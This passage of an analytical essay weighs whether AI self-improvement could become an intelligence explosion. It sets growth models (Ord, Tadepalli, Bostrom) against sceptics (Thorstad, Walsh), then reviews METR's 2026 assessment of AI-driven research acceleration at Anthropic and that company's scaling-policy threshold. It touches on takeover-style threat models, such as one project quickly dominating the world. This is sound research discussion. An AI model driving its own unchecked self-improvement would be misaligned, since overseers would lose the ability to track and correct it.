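| Time since the start | Six-month rounds | Halving rounds | Halving rounds, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
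| 11.9 months | 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 12 months | 4 | Infinite | 16 |
| 24 months | 16 | – | 65,536 |

The six-month rounds produce ordinary exponential growth, with capability quadrupling every year. The halving rounds last 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, which adds up to exactly a year. If each round takes at least a month, growth speeds up for the first ten and a half months and then becomes exponential, with capability doubling every month, or multiplying by 4,096 every year.

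Chalmers described a similar case, in which each machine is both twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Chalmers added that the laws of physics would stop the process before it reached infinity. The idea of ever-faster generations goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster.

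Each generation of self-improvement seems very likely to need some minimum amount of time. Ord gives examples of loops that take decades, such as replacing the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips, and others that take months, such as improving how developers train a model. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it within seconds, but if the model itself stays the same, the AI will probably soon run out of useful changes. Eth and Davidson consider AI that speeds up its own training, which would shorten each generation. Ord accepts that this could work for a while, but expects training time to reach a minimum eventually.

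He therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI takes over the research and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally slows as capability approaches some limit.

Rising growth rates are therefore not a sign of an approaching singularity. Suppose capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on. After a year it would be about 310 times its starting level, but it would never become infinite, even if the pattern continued for ever. Ord suggests that regulators could require AI companies to report their generation times, because no one can tell from growth rates alone whether the rounds are getting shorter.

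His argument makes a singularity in the mathematical sense unlikely, but it does little to rule out an explosion in Good's sense. Even if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### More workers or better ones

Many of these models also leave out intelligence. When *A* is the efficiency of software, growth in *A* means the same chips can do the work of more researchers, not that any researcher becomes more intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". It might produce the million copies of an average researcher, or a billion, without leading to an idea that an average researcher could never have.

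He treats such models as a lower bound, since AI could spend some of its effort on becoming more intelligent whenever that helped more. That is reasonable if greater intelligence is achievable. But Ord also doubts that unlimited computing would be enough for AI to excel at every kind of intellectual work. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and AI might stop improving on tasks where it can't. Software could then become far more efficient while AI remained worse than people at some things.

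*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) tries to separate the two. Tadepalli objects that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, AI research consists of many tasks. *Capability* is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on them with a given amount of computing.

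If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on any new tasks, the tasks that only people can do will limit research output, as the slow human steps do in Jones's account of weak links. How much they limit it depends on how much doing more of one task can make up for doing less of another. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about this, AI that could do 90 per cent of the tasks would raise research output by at most a factor of about 370, even with unlimited computing. If extra work on one task could not make up for another at all, the limit would be a factor of 10.

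Now suppose that AI takes on more and more tasks without becoming more efficient, so the same computing power has to be spread over all of them. If that computing power can do the work of 1,000 researchers, a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers can never do the work of more than 2,000, however many tasks AI learns. The effective workforce stops growing, and progress gradually slows as the problems get harder.

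An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

λ and β mean the same as before. When the underlying technology improves by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent. σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If η is 1, the condition on efficiency is λ > β, as in the simpler model. The condition on capability is new, and no amount of efficiency can make up for failing it.

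Tadepalli then estimates whether AI meets the two conditions. For efficiency, he divides the yearly growth in what AI can do with a given amount of computing by the yearly growth in research staff. This gives 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, and anything above 1 meets the condition. At 1.07, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient each time total research effort doubles, slightly more than the required twofold gain. But the 95 per cent range runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the true value could be well below 1.

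Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he measures capability using METR's data on the longest tasks that AI completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. He assumes that AI can do every task up to that limit and none beyond it, and that research tasks vary in length much as METR's do. On those assumptions, each time the limit doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the tasks that people still have to do. This gives an estimate of 3.45, again with a threshold of 1 and a wide range, from 0.60 to 8.22.

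When Tadepalli drew the uncertain figures at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. In another 37 per cent, only efficiency fell short. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the draws reflect the spread of published estimates and the model may be wrong. The model leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments, AI that has better judgement than any human about which research to pursue, and research that AI does entirely by itself.

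More usefully, he finds that efficiency is usually the weaker of the two. The evidence is also worst for efficiency. One of his sources implies that software becomes about 3.2 times as efficient every year, while another implies a gain of only about 9 per cent. Learning the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while learning everything else would remove only 24 per cent. Other researchers' central estimates of the same ratio run from about 0.8, for computer chess, up to 4. That range is wide enough to allow either an explosion or a gradual slowdown.

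The model doesn't fully address Tadepalli's complaint about the students, because it measures capability only on tasks that people can already do. If AI becomes better than any human at one of these tasks, the model counts this as greater efficiency, equivalent to doing the task adequately more often. It describes how AI might replace human researchers but leaves out most of what happens once AI has surpassed them.

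### What the equations cannot show

Measurements over a short period cannot reveal whether growth will end in an explosion. Suppose that the true exponent is 0.9, 1 or 1.1, with *k* and the starting capability again set to 1:

| *r* | At time 1 | At time 5 | At time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | Infinite |

At time 1, the highest figure is about 11 per cent above the lowest, which is probably less than the error in any existing measure of AI's general ability. By time 10, one curve has become infinite and another has reached only about a thousand. Estimates as close to the threshold as Tadepalli's 1.07 therefore can't establish whether self-improvement would become an explosion, even if the model behind them is right.

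The exponent may also change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of research more than others, which could cause a "growth spurt" that soon ends. Suppose training a model involves two steps, each of which uses half the computing. If AI makes one of them 10 times as efficient, the whole process becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that step needed no computing at all, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. Someone who measured progress during the spurt might find an exponent well above 1 and wrongly expect it to last.

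How fast growth appears also depends on the measure. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks steady on the usual rating scale but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a given opponent. Growth can therefore be faster than exponential on one reasonable scale and slower on another. Switching between these scales does not affect whether growth becomes infinite, but other measures can become infinite when nothing dramatic has happened. For example, a system that fails once in 100 tasks completes an average of 100 tasks per failure. If it becomes perfectly reliable at that one kind of work, the average becomes infinite.

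METR's task lengths have much the same weakness. If the longest task AI could complete became infinitely long, AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests, but it might still be unable to learn from its work.

An equation for one ability also can't show what will happen to others. An explosion in programming would bring an explosion in science only if the two were sufficiently connected, which Chalmers left as an open question. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" capabilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that are useful in the wider economy. AI might become extraordinarily good at making AI software more efficient while its other abilities improved at an ordinary pace, perhaps because it lacked suitable data to learn them from. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines the stronger claim that recursive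 self-improvement will accelerate the general intelligence of artificial agents, which an equation for software efficiency doesn't establish.

Finally, none of these equations sets the level at which growth will stop. Ord lists many possible limits, including the maximum performance of current kinds of chip or neural network and a lack of training data for some skills. Any of these could stop an explosion long before it reached the limits of intelligence itself. The same equation would fit the early stages whether AI later stalled just above the best human researchers or far beyond them.

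## Whether diminishing returns would stop an explosion

The growth equations don't determine how long any acceleration would last, and Thorstad bases his argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* on this limitation. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough to far surpass ours.

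### The hypothesis Thorstad rejects

The hypothesis holds that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until they are orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depends on them. Predicting that AI will speed up research for a few years, or that the economy will grow faster, is a much weaker claim.

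Exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level during the eighteenth month and becomes infinite at the end of that month. Thorstad gives no exact timescale, but in *Summary*, a plain-language account of Thorstad's paper, Harris writes that the whole process would take years or months at most.

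Thorstad stresses how long growth lasts because fast growth often stops. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

He concludes that the hypothesis starts with a low probability and needs unusually strong evidence. Defenders can answer that world economic growth has accelerated over the very long run, so another acceleration would have precedent. That precedent makes a burst of faster growth less surprising, but it doesn't show that the burst would continue across several orders of magnitude.

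### Harder ideas and more workers

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. People catch the careless fish near the surface first, and each later catch takes longer. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He also cites the chip industry's falling research productivity.

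Research gets harder partly because there is a large body of knowledge to master, and AI researchers would be better at this than people. But Thorstad thinks most of the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so changing who works on them won't remove it. Even a mild decline in research productivity would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes a similar argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If an AI's first improvement adds 50 per cent of its original intelligence, and each later gain is half the size of the last, the AI never quite doubles its original intelligence. If each gain were instead 90 per cent as large as the last, it would end up almost six times as intelligent as it began.

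In the growth equation, harder problems don't prevent acceleration if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Keeping chip density growing at the same rate took about 14 per cent more research effort with each doubling. Over ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain in density, the required effort would rise less than fourfold. If the researchers were AI programs whose number doubled each time density did, there would be about a thousand times as many of them by then. Even if duplicated work meant they contributed only as much as 128 times the original workforce, that would far exceed the increase in required effort.

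This example shows that evidence of falling research productivity is not enough to rule out an explosion. Thorstad is right that the decline compounds, but the growth of an AI workforce would compound too. The example doesn't show that an explosion will happen, though, because software may get harder to improve much faster than chips did.

### Bottlenecks

Thorstad also argues that a single *bottleneck* can slow the whole process. In one version, which he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, the slowest steps of a program limit its speed, as with Jones's weak links. Improving hardware also involves slow steps, such as mining materials, building factories and generating power. Thorstad doesn't believe that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

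Experiments may be the most important bottleneck in research. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who has to test ideas one at a time. Intelligence affects which idea the researcher tests, but not how long the test takes. Let *q* be the chance that the researcher picks the best available idea deliberately. Otherwise the researcher picks at random, and a share *p* of the ideas are productive. The chance that the next test is worthwhile is then

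*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*

If a tenth of the ideas are productive, a researcher with *q* at 0.1 picks a productive one 19 per cent of the time. A perfect judge always does, and so makes progress about 5.3 times as fast. As productive ideas become rarer, this advantage approaches a limit of tenfold. If half the ideas are productive, it is only 1.8-fold, because even a poor judge often picks a productive one.

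Luuk then simulated longer searches, in which some discoveries had to come before others. A perfect judge needed 9.4 units of time to make every available discovery when tests were quick, as they might be in software. It needed 902 units when each test took a hundred times as long, as in a physical laboratory. The settings also differed in how the discoveries depended on one another, but the longer tests account for most of the gap.

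AI research falls between these settings. Its experiments run on computers, so nobody has to wait for cells to grow, but large training runs still take weeks or months and use scarce chips. Luuk accepts that purely digital work weakens the bottleneck.

The model also leaves out several ways around the experimental bottleneck. A more intelligent researcher might design quicker tests, learn more from each result or replace a large experiment with many small ones, and a laboratory can run tests in parallel. Small experiments can help only so much, however, because some improvements work only in very large models, as Erdil points out. There is good reason to expect experiments to slow an explosion, but not to apply Luuk's tenfold ceiling to AI research.

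Even a bottleneck that can't be removed may leave room for a great deal of progress. Thorstad is right that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but growth could slow from an infinite rate and still be extremely fast.

### Physical limits

Thorstad sees the problems of chip-making as a warning about self-improvement in general. Packing more transistors into the same area sends more energy through it, which can overheat the chip. Chip factories cost billions of dollars. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so quantum effects increasingly interfere with them. Engineers may find ways around such limits, but Thorstad expects growth to slow while they look.

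Diminishing returns are plausible for any one technology, but they are much weaker evidence of where the limits of intelligence lie. The brain already achieves human-level intelligence on 20 watts, and nothing suggests that it is the best possible use of that power. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes tests that operators could run on records of power use, data bandwidth and benchmark scores to see whether such limits are constraining growth.

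Walsh adds that intelligence might have limits that emerge from its complexity rather than directly from the laws of physics. He compares them to Dunbar's number, an estimate based on primate brain sizes that people can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think human intelligence is close to such a limit, but also little reason to think the limit is far above us.

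Some problems also get harder so quickly as they grow that better machines barely help. For example, suppose a program finds the shortest delivery route by checking every possible order of 20 stops. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only 22 stops in the same time. Walsh concedes that AI usually relies on approximate methods that work well in practice, though these have limits too. People face the same mathematical limits, so this argument shows that a superintelligence's abilities would be limited, but not that they would be only slightly greater than people's.

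### Smarter machines or more copies

Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence rises more slowly than the hardware it runs on. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only roughly linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks anyone who believes this to explain what it means.

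Part of the difference comes from the choice of scale, as in Ord's chess example. Walsh concedes this, although he is a sceptic. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a measure of performance that does grow exponentially. METR's task lengths are an obvious candidate, although they cover only some kinds of work.

A more serious problem for his objection is that an explosion doesn't require each AI researcher's intelligence to rise in proportion to computing power, because a laboratory could use the extra computing to run more researchers. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers University and Tom Davidson rely on this in *Rebooting the singularity*, their reply to recent sceptics. By default, they assume that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to *effective computing*, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software.

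When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that two copies of an AI would lack the different ideas and training that two new colleagues bring. Kirk-Giannini asked the commenter to imagine Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. A company that keeps hiring engineers has to settle for weaker ones as the best run out, but it could copy Ava without losing talent, and her copies could retrain and develop new ideas. The commenter accepted that a few copies would help in proportion to their number, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all her blind spots.

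The objection could change the outcome even if it were only partly right. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, progress accelerates if each doubling of software efficiency increases the effective research workforce by more than about 64 per cent. If the workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, it doubles, which is more than enough, but an increase of 60 per cent would be too small. Copying several dissimilar researchers would reduce the problem. Nobody has yet run a laboratory of this kind, so the assumption of proportional growth remains a guess.

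### Recalcitrance

Bostrom's argument for an explosion uses the equation

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving a system. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If an AI's design effort rises in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth, which is faster, by assuming that recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles.

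Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that it would be easy to make an AI more intelligent. Engineers could simplify the first brain emulation or run it on better hardware, and an AI could absorb the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue all the way to superintelligence. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, although no single person has read it. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that an AI might make rapid progress once its general reasoning became good enough to work on itself. Thorstad thinks both suggestions merely restate the hypothesis without supporting evidence.

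Bostrom's main historical evidence is that computing capacity doubled about every 18 months under what he takes to be roughly constant effort. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the one before, so if effort was constant, the effort needed per unit halved each time. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, since chip research rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that intelligence did not double whenever capacity did.

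The rise in research effort only slightly weakens Bostrom's argument by itself. Chip density grew about 3 million-fold over the same period, so the effort needed for each additional unit of density still fell by a factor of more than 100,000. With that trend, the returns exponent in Bostrom's equation falls from 2 to about 1.8, which still produces a finite-time singularity. Percentage gains did become harder, as Thorstad says, but Bostrom's recalcitrance measures the effort needed for each additional unit, not for each percentage gain.

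Thorstad's criticism therefore depends on intelligence having risen much more slowly than capacity. If intelligence rose by equal steps while research effort grew 18-fold, each step took more effort, so recalcitrance increased. Bostrom gives no good reason to reject that reading, so his historical argument fails. The loop could still keep going, because the amount of research AI can do may depend more on the number of copies than on the intelligence of each.

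Thorstad argues that Chalmers's example of Alan Turing can't show that proportional gains would continue through many generations, because Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Intelligence is therefore different from the ability to design intelligent systems, and Chalmers's argument requires that greater intelligence improve that ability.

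### Thinking faster and learning to improve

Walsh makes a similar distinction between being good at a task and being able to get better at it. He considers this one of the strongest arguments against a singularity. By 2016, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but a program that recognised speech better was no better at inventing learning algorithms, so people had to improve the algorithms. Humans also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning in general.

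The speech example is less convincing now that AI systems write much of the software companies use to build the next AI systems. Machine-learning research is itself a task that developers can train AI to do. Chalmers's point about teachers also weakens the comparison with people, because AI designers can change the machine itself. But Walsh's distinction still matters for tasks such as choosing a research direction, because getting better at writing code may not make AI better at them.

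He also adapts Vinge's example of the dog, arguing that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess, and adds that human expertise depends on years of experience as well as speed. This is a good objection to forecasts based only on computer power, but it is weaker once AI reaches the human level. Unlike the dog, that AI could already do research, and a faster version would do more of it.

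In many accounts, the explosion begins when AI reaches the human level, and Walsh asks why that level should be a tipping point. Human intelligence covers a range, and nothing guarantees that people are intelligent enough to build a machine that could start the process. He is right that the human level isn't special in itself, but it matters in practice because progress depends on the supply of human researchers until AI can replace them.

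In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) examined each of Walsh's arguments and reached similar conclusions, but gave more weight to the possibility that a singularity will happen. Neither Yampolskiy nor Walsh claims a proof.

### A shorter explosion

Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes AI "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Several of his opponents have retreated to roughly that position. The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* dismisses the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but defends the idea that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities enough to matter for safety. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson likewise distinguish a weak hypothesis from a strong one. They consider the weak one nearly as worrying and much easier to defend, but think the strong one also deserves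 serious attention.

Thorstad objected to this move in an interview recorded in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He said that until recently everyone had agreed the hypothesis was about accelerating growth and a fundamental break in history. In his view, people who add the word "weak" are backing away from their original claim, and the new claim needs its own discussion.

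He is right that one can refute the strong hypothesis and still defend the weak one. But the weak one may be enough for superintelligence to arrive rapidly. Suppose going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take 30 years at the ordinary pace of research. If AI made research ten times as fast, it would take three years, and the acceleration could then end without anything having grown by orders of magnitude.

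A short burst gives less support to Bostrom's fear that one project could quickly come to dominate the world. Thorstad points out that slower progress leaves rivals more time to compete and everyone else more time to react. Anyone who argues that less powerful machines could cause a catastrophe would also have to explain in more detail how. These points concern the danger from superintelligence, not whether it will exist.

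In the same Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad acknowledged that researchers had built models that support the opposite conclusion to his. He declined to forecast the course of AI, and criticised both sceptics and optimists for making predictions without good grounds. He said some sceptics had claimed AI would never do something that it then did six months later.

### Slow growth and distant dates

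Thorstad gives 2 per cent a year as an example of growth in intelligence too slow for an explosion. Even at that rate, machines would become a thousand times more intelligent in about 350 years, which is within the few centuries that Chalmers's argument covers. Walsh doubts that there will be a singularity, but in 2016 he predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and thought that people might have to program much of it themselves, "painfully".

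Harder ideas and bottlenecks would mainly delay superintelligence, provided that research continues. To argue that even slow progress would not get there, an opponent would have to show that the gains level off below superintelligence. Walsh makes two arguments of this kind, that each gain might be half the one before and that intelligence may have a natural limit. He offers both as possibilities and gives no evidence of where such a limit would lie.

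## What has been measured so far

Thorstad and Walsh expect harder problems to slow any loop of self-improvement. By the end of 2026, that expectation could be compared with data, because AI companies were using their own models to build new ones. If the models help much, capability should rise faster than it did when people did nearly all the research. Showing this requires measuring capability consistently over several years, then separating AI's contribution from the effects of more staff, more computing power and new ideas.

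### Public benchmark scores

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared progress on four measures: Epoch AI's capability index, METR's task lengths on a logarithmic scale, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. The comparison came out more than six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

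Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early scores on each measure and checked how well each curve predicted later scores, mainly over the following six months. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, although Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models appeared.

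A pair of straight lines describes a single change of pace with steady progress before and after it, as a one-off gain would produce. Continued acceleration is still possible, because several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted individual measures well. The timing suggests a cause other than AI doing research, since in 2024 companies began to train models more heavily with reinforcement learning and to let them use more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

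### Anthropic's own measures

Public scores don't show how a company produced its models, but Anthropic has published several measures of that. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing a training run, from research, which includes deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results. It reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much worse at choosing goals. Walsh's distinction between doing a task well and knowing how to improve therefore still applies, though to less of the work than in 2016.

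In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The share of work Claude leads doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps people with the remaining work, so the true speed-up could be larger.

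Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on such a survey and found that the results provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the sample size and the wording of the questions, and cited its own earlier research, which had found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before being able to do all of the work.

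### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this was about as much work as two and a half full-time jobs. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

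METR interviewed about fifteen employees and saw information that companies normally keep secret. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research AI had done on its own.

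METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

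The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests this gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Either way, a doubling at Anthropic doesn't imply one across the industry. Epoch AI's public index, which covers released models from all companies, had risen steadily over the two years to September 2026.

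The public and private pictures differ partly because the private one includes models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. METR's figure for the speed-up is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer models. thezvi says that, from the released models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check their scores.

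The estimates have also changed quickly. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's document on Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The rise from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 may not mean that the speed-up itself is accelerating, because each figure covers a different set of models and all three fall within METR's confidence interval.

METR gives reasons why its estimate might be too high or too low. AECI consists mainly of tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to a normal pace look like acceleration. But AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice, and further automation could raise the pace again.

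### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in training computing, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using far more computing power than before, but had not increased it faster than in the past. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted.

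METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. Suppose the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2. AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2, so AI would have raised the pace by about two-thirds. METR considers the 80 per cent very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public report.

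The gains staff report look much larger. In informal polls on the company's Slack, people who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier was about half that. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. For example, an engineer might write a program in an hour instead of a day, but still wait a week for the experiment that uses it.

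Most of the help still comes from AI working with people. Anthropic staff told METR that fully autonomous work plays a smaller part, although METR saw signs that it would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an essay on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future.

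METR also looked for the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad and Erdil emphasise, and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of several bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more information. The finding counts against the idea that a bottleneck in experiments had already stopped the loop, but it covers only one year, so it is little evidence about a problem that builds up over ten years.

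### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Before publication, Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its conclusions and disclose which ones depended on the removed evidence.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the decision to withhold the details. He accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a sensible reason to withhold a training method, but the conclusions are still harder to verify as a result.

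The unpublished evidence is not necessarily stronger than what METR published. METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. thezvi, however, reads the report as implying a stronger case than METR was allowed to make. METR's judgement deserves considerable weight because it saw the data and had no fee at stake. But for a reader who has only the published numbers, the doubling is still a well-informed estimate with a wide margin of error.

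### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company intends to take as its models improve, contains a threshold for automated research. One way to meet it is to build a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Another is to observe or expect progress at twice the normal pace, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. For the second, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic must compare the new pace with the fastest extended progress it made without significant help from AI, and must judge that the trend is likely to lead to further acceleration.

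This standard is stricter than METR's headline comparison, which compared the past year with an average over the previous 19 months. If progress was unusually slow in those 19 months, the pace could be double that average and still be less than twice the fastest earlier pace.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said leading indicators showed AI speeding up progress by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

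The public wording was accurate, but a reader could have taken "less than 2" to mean 1.2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

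Anthropic changed its position in November, while preparing to sell shares to the public. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met it, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. A document dated 9 November said that Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic thinks its research is going.

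A policy based on expectations makes sense for safety, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind them has happened. But the determination is weak evidence, because the filing doesn't name the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them. Anthropic also removed forecasts of future models' scores, among other material, from METR's report. On 5 November, McCandlish promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". A week later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom, and Anthropic was still promising further reports.

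### From twice the progress to ten times the research speed

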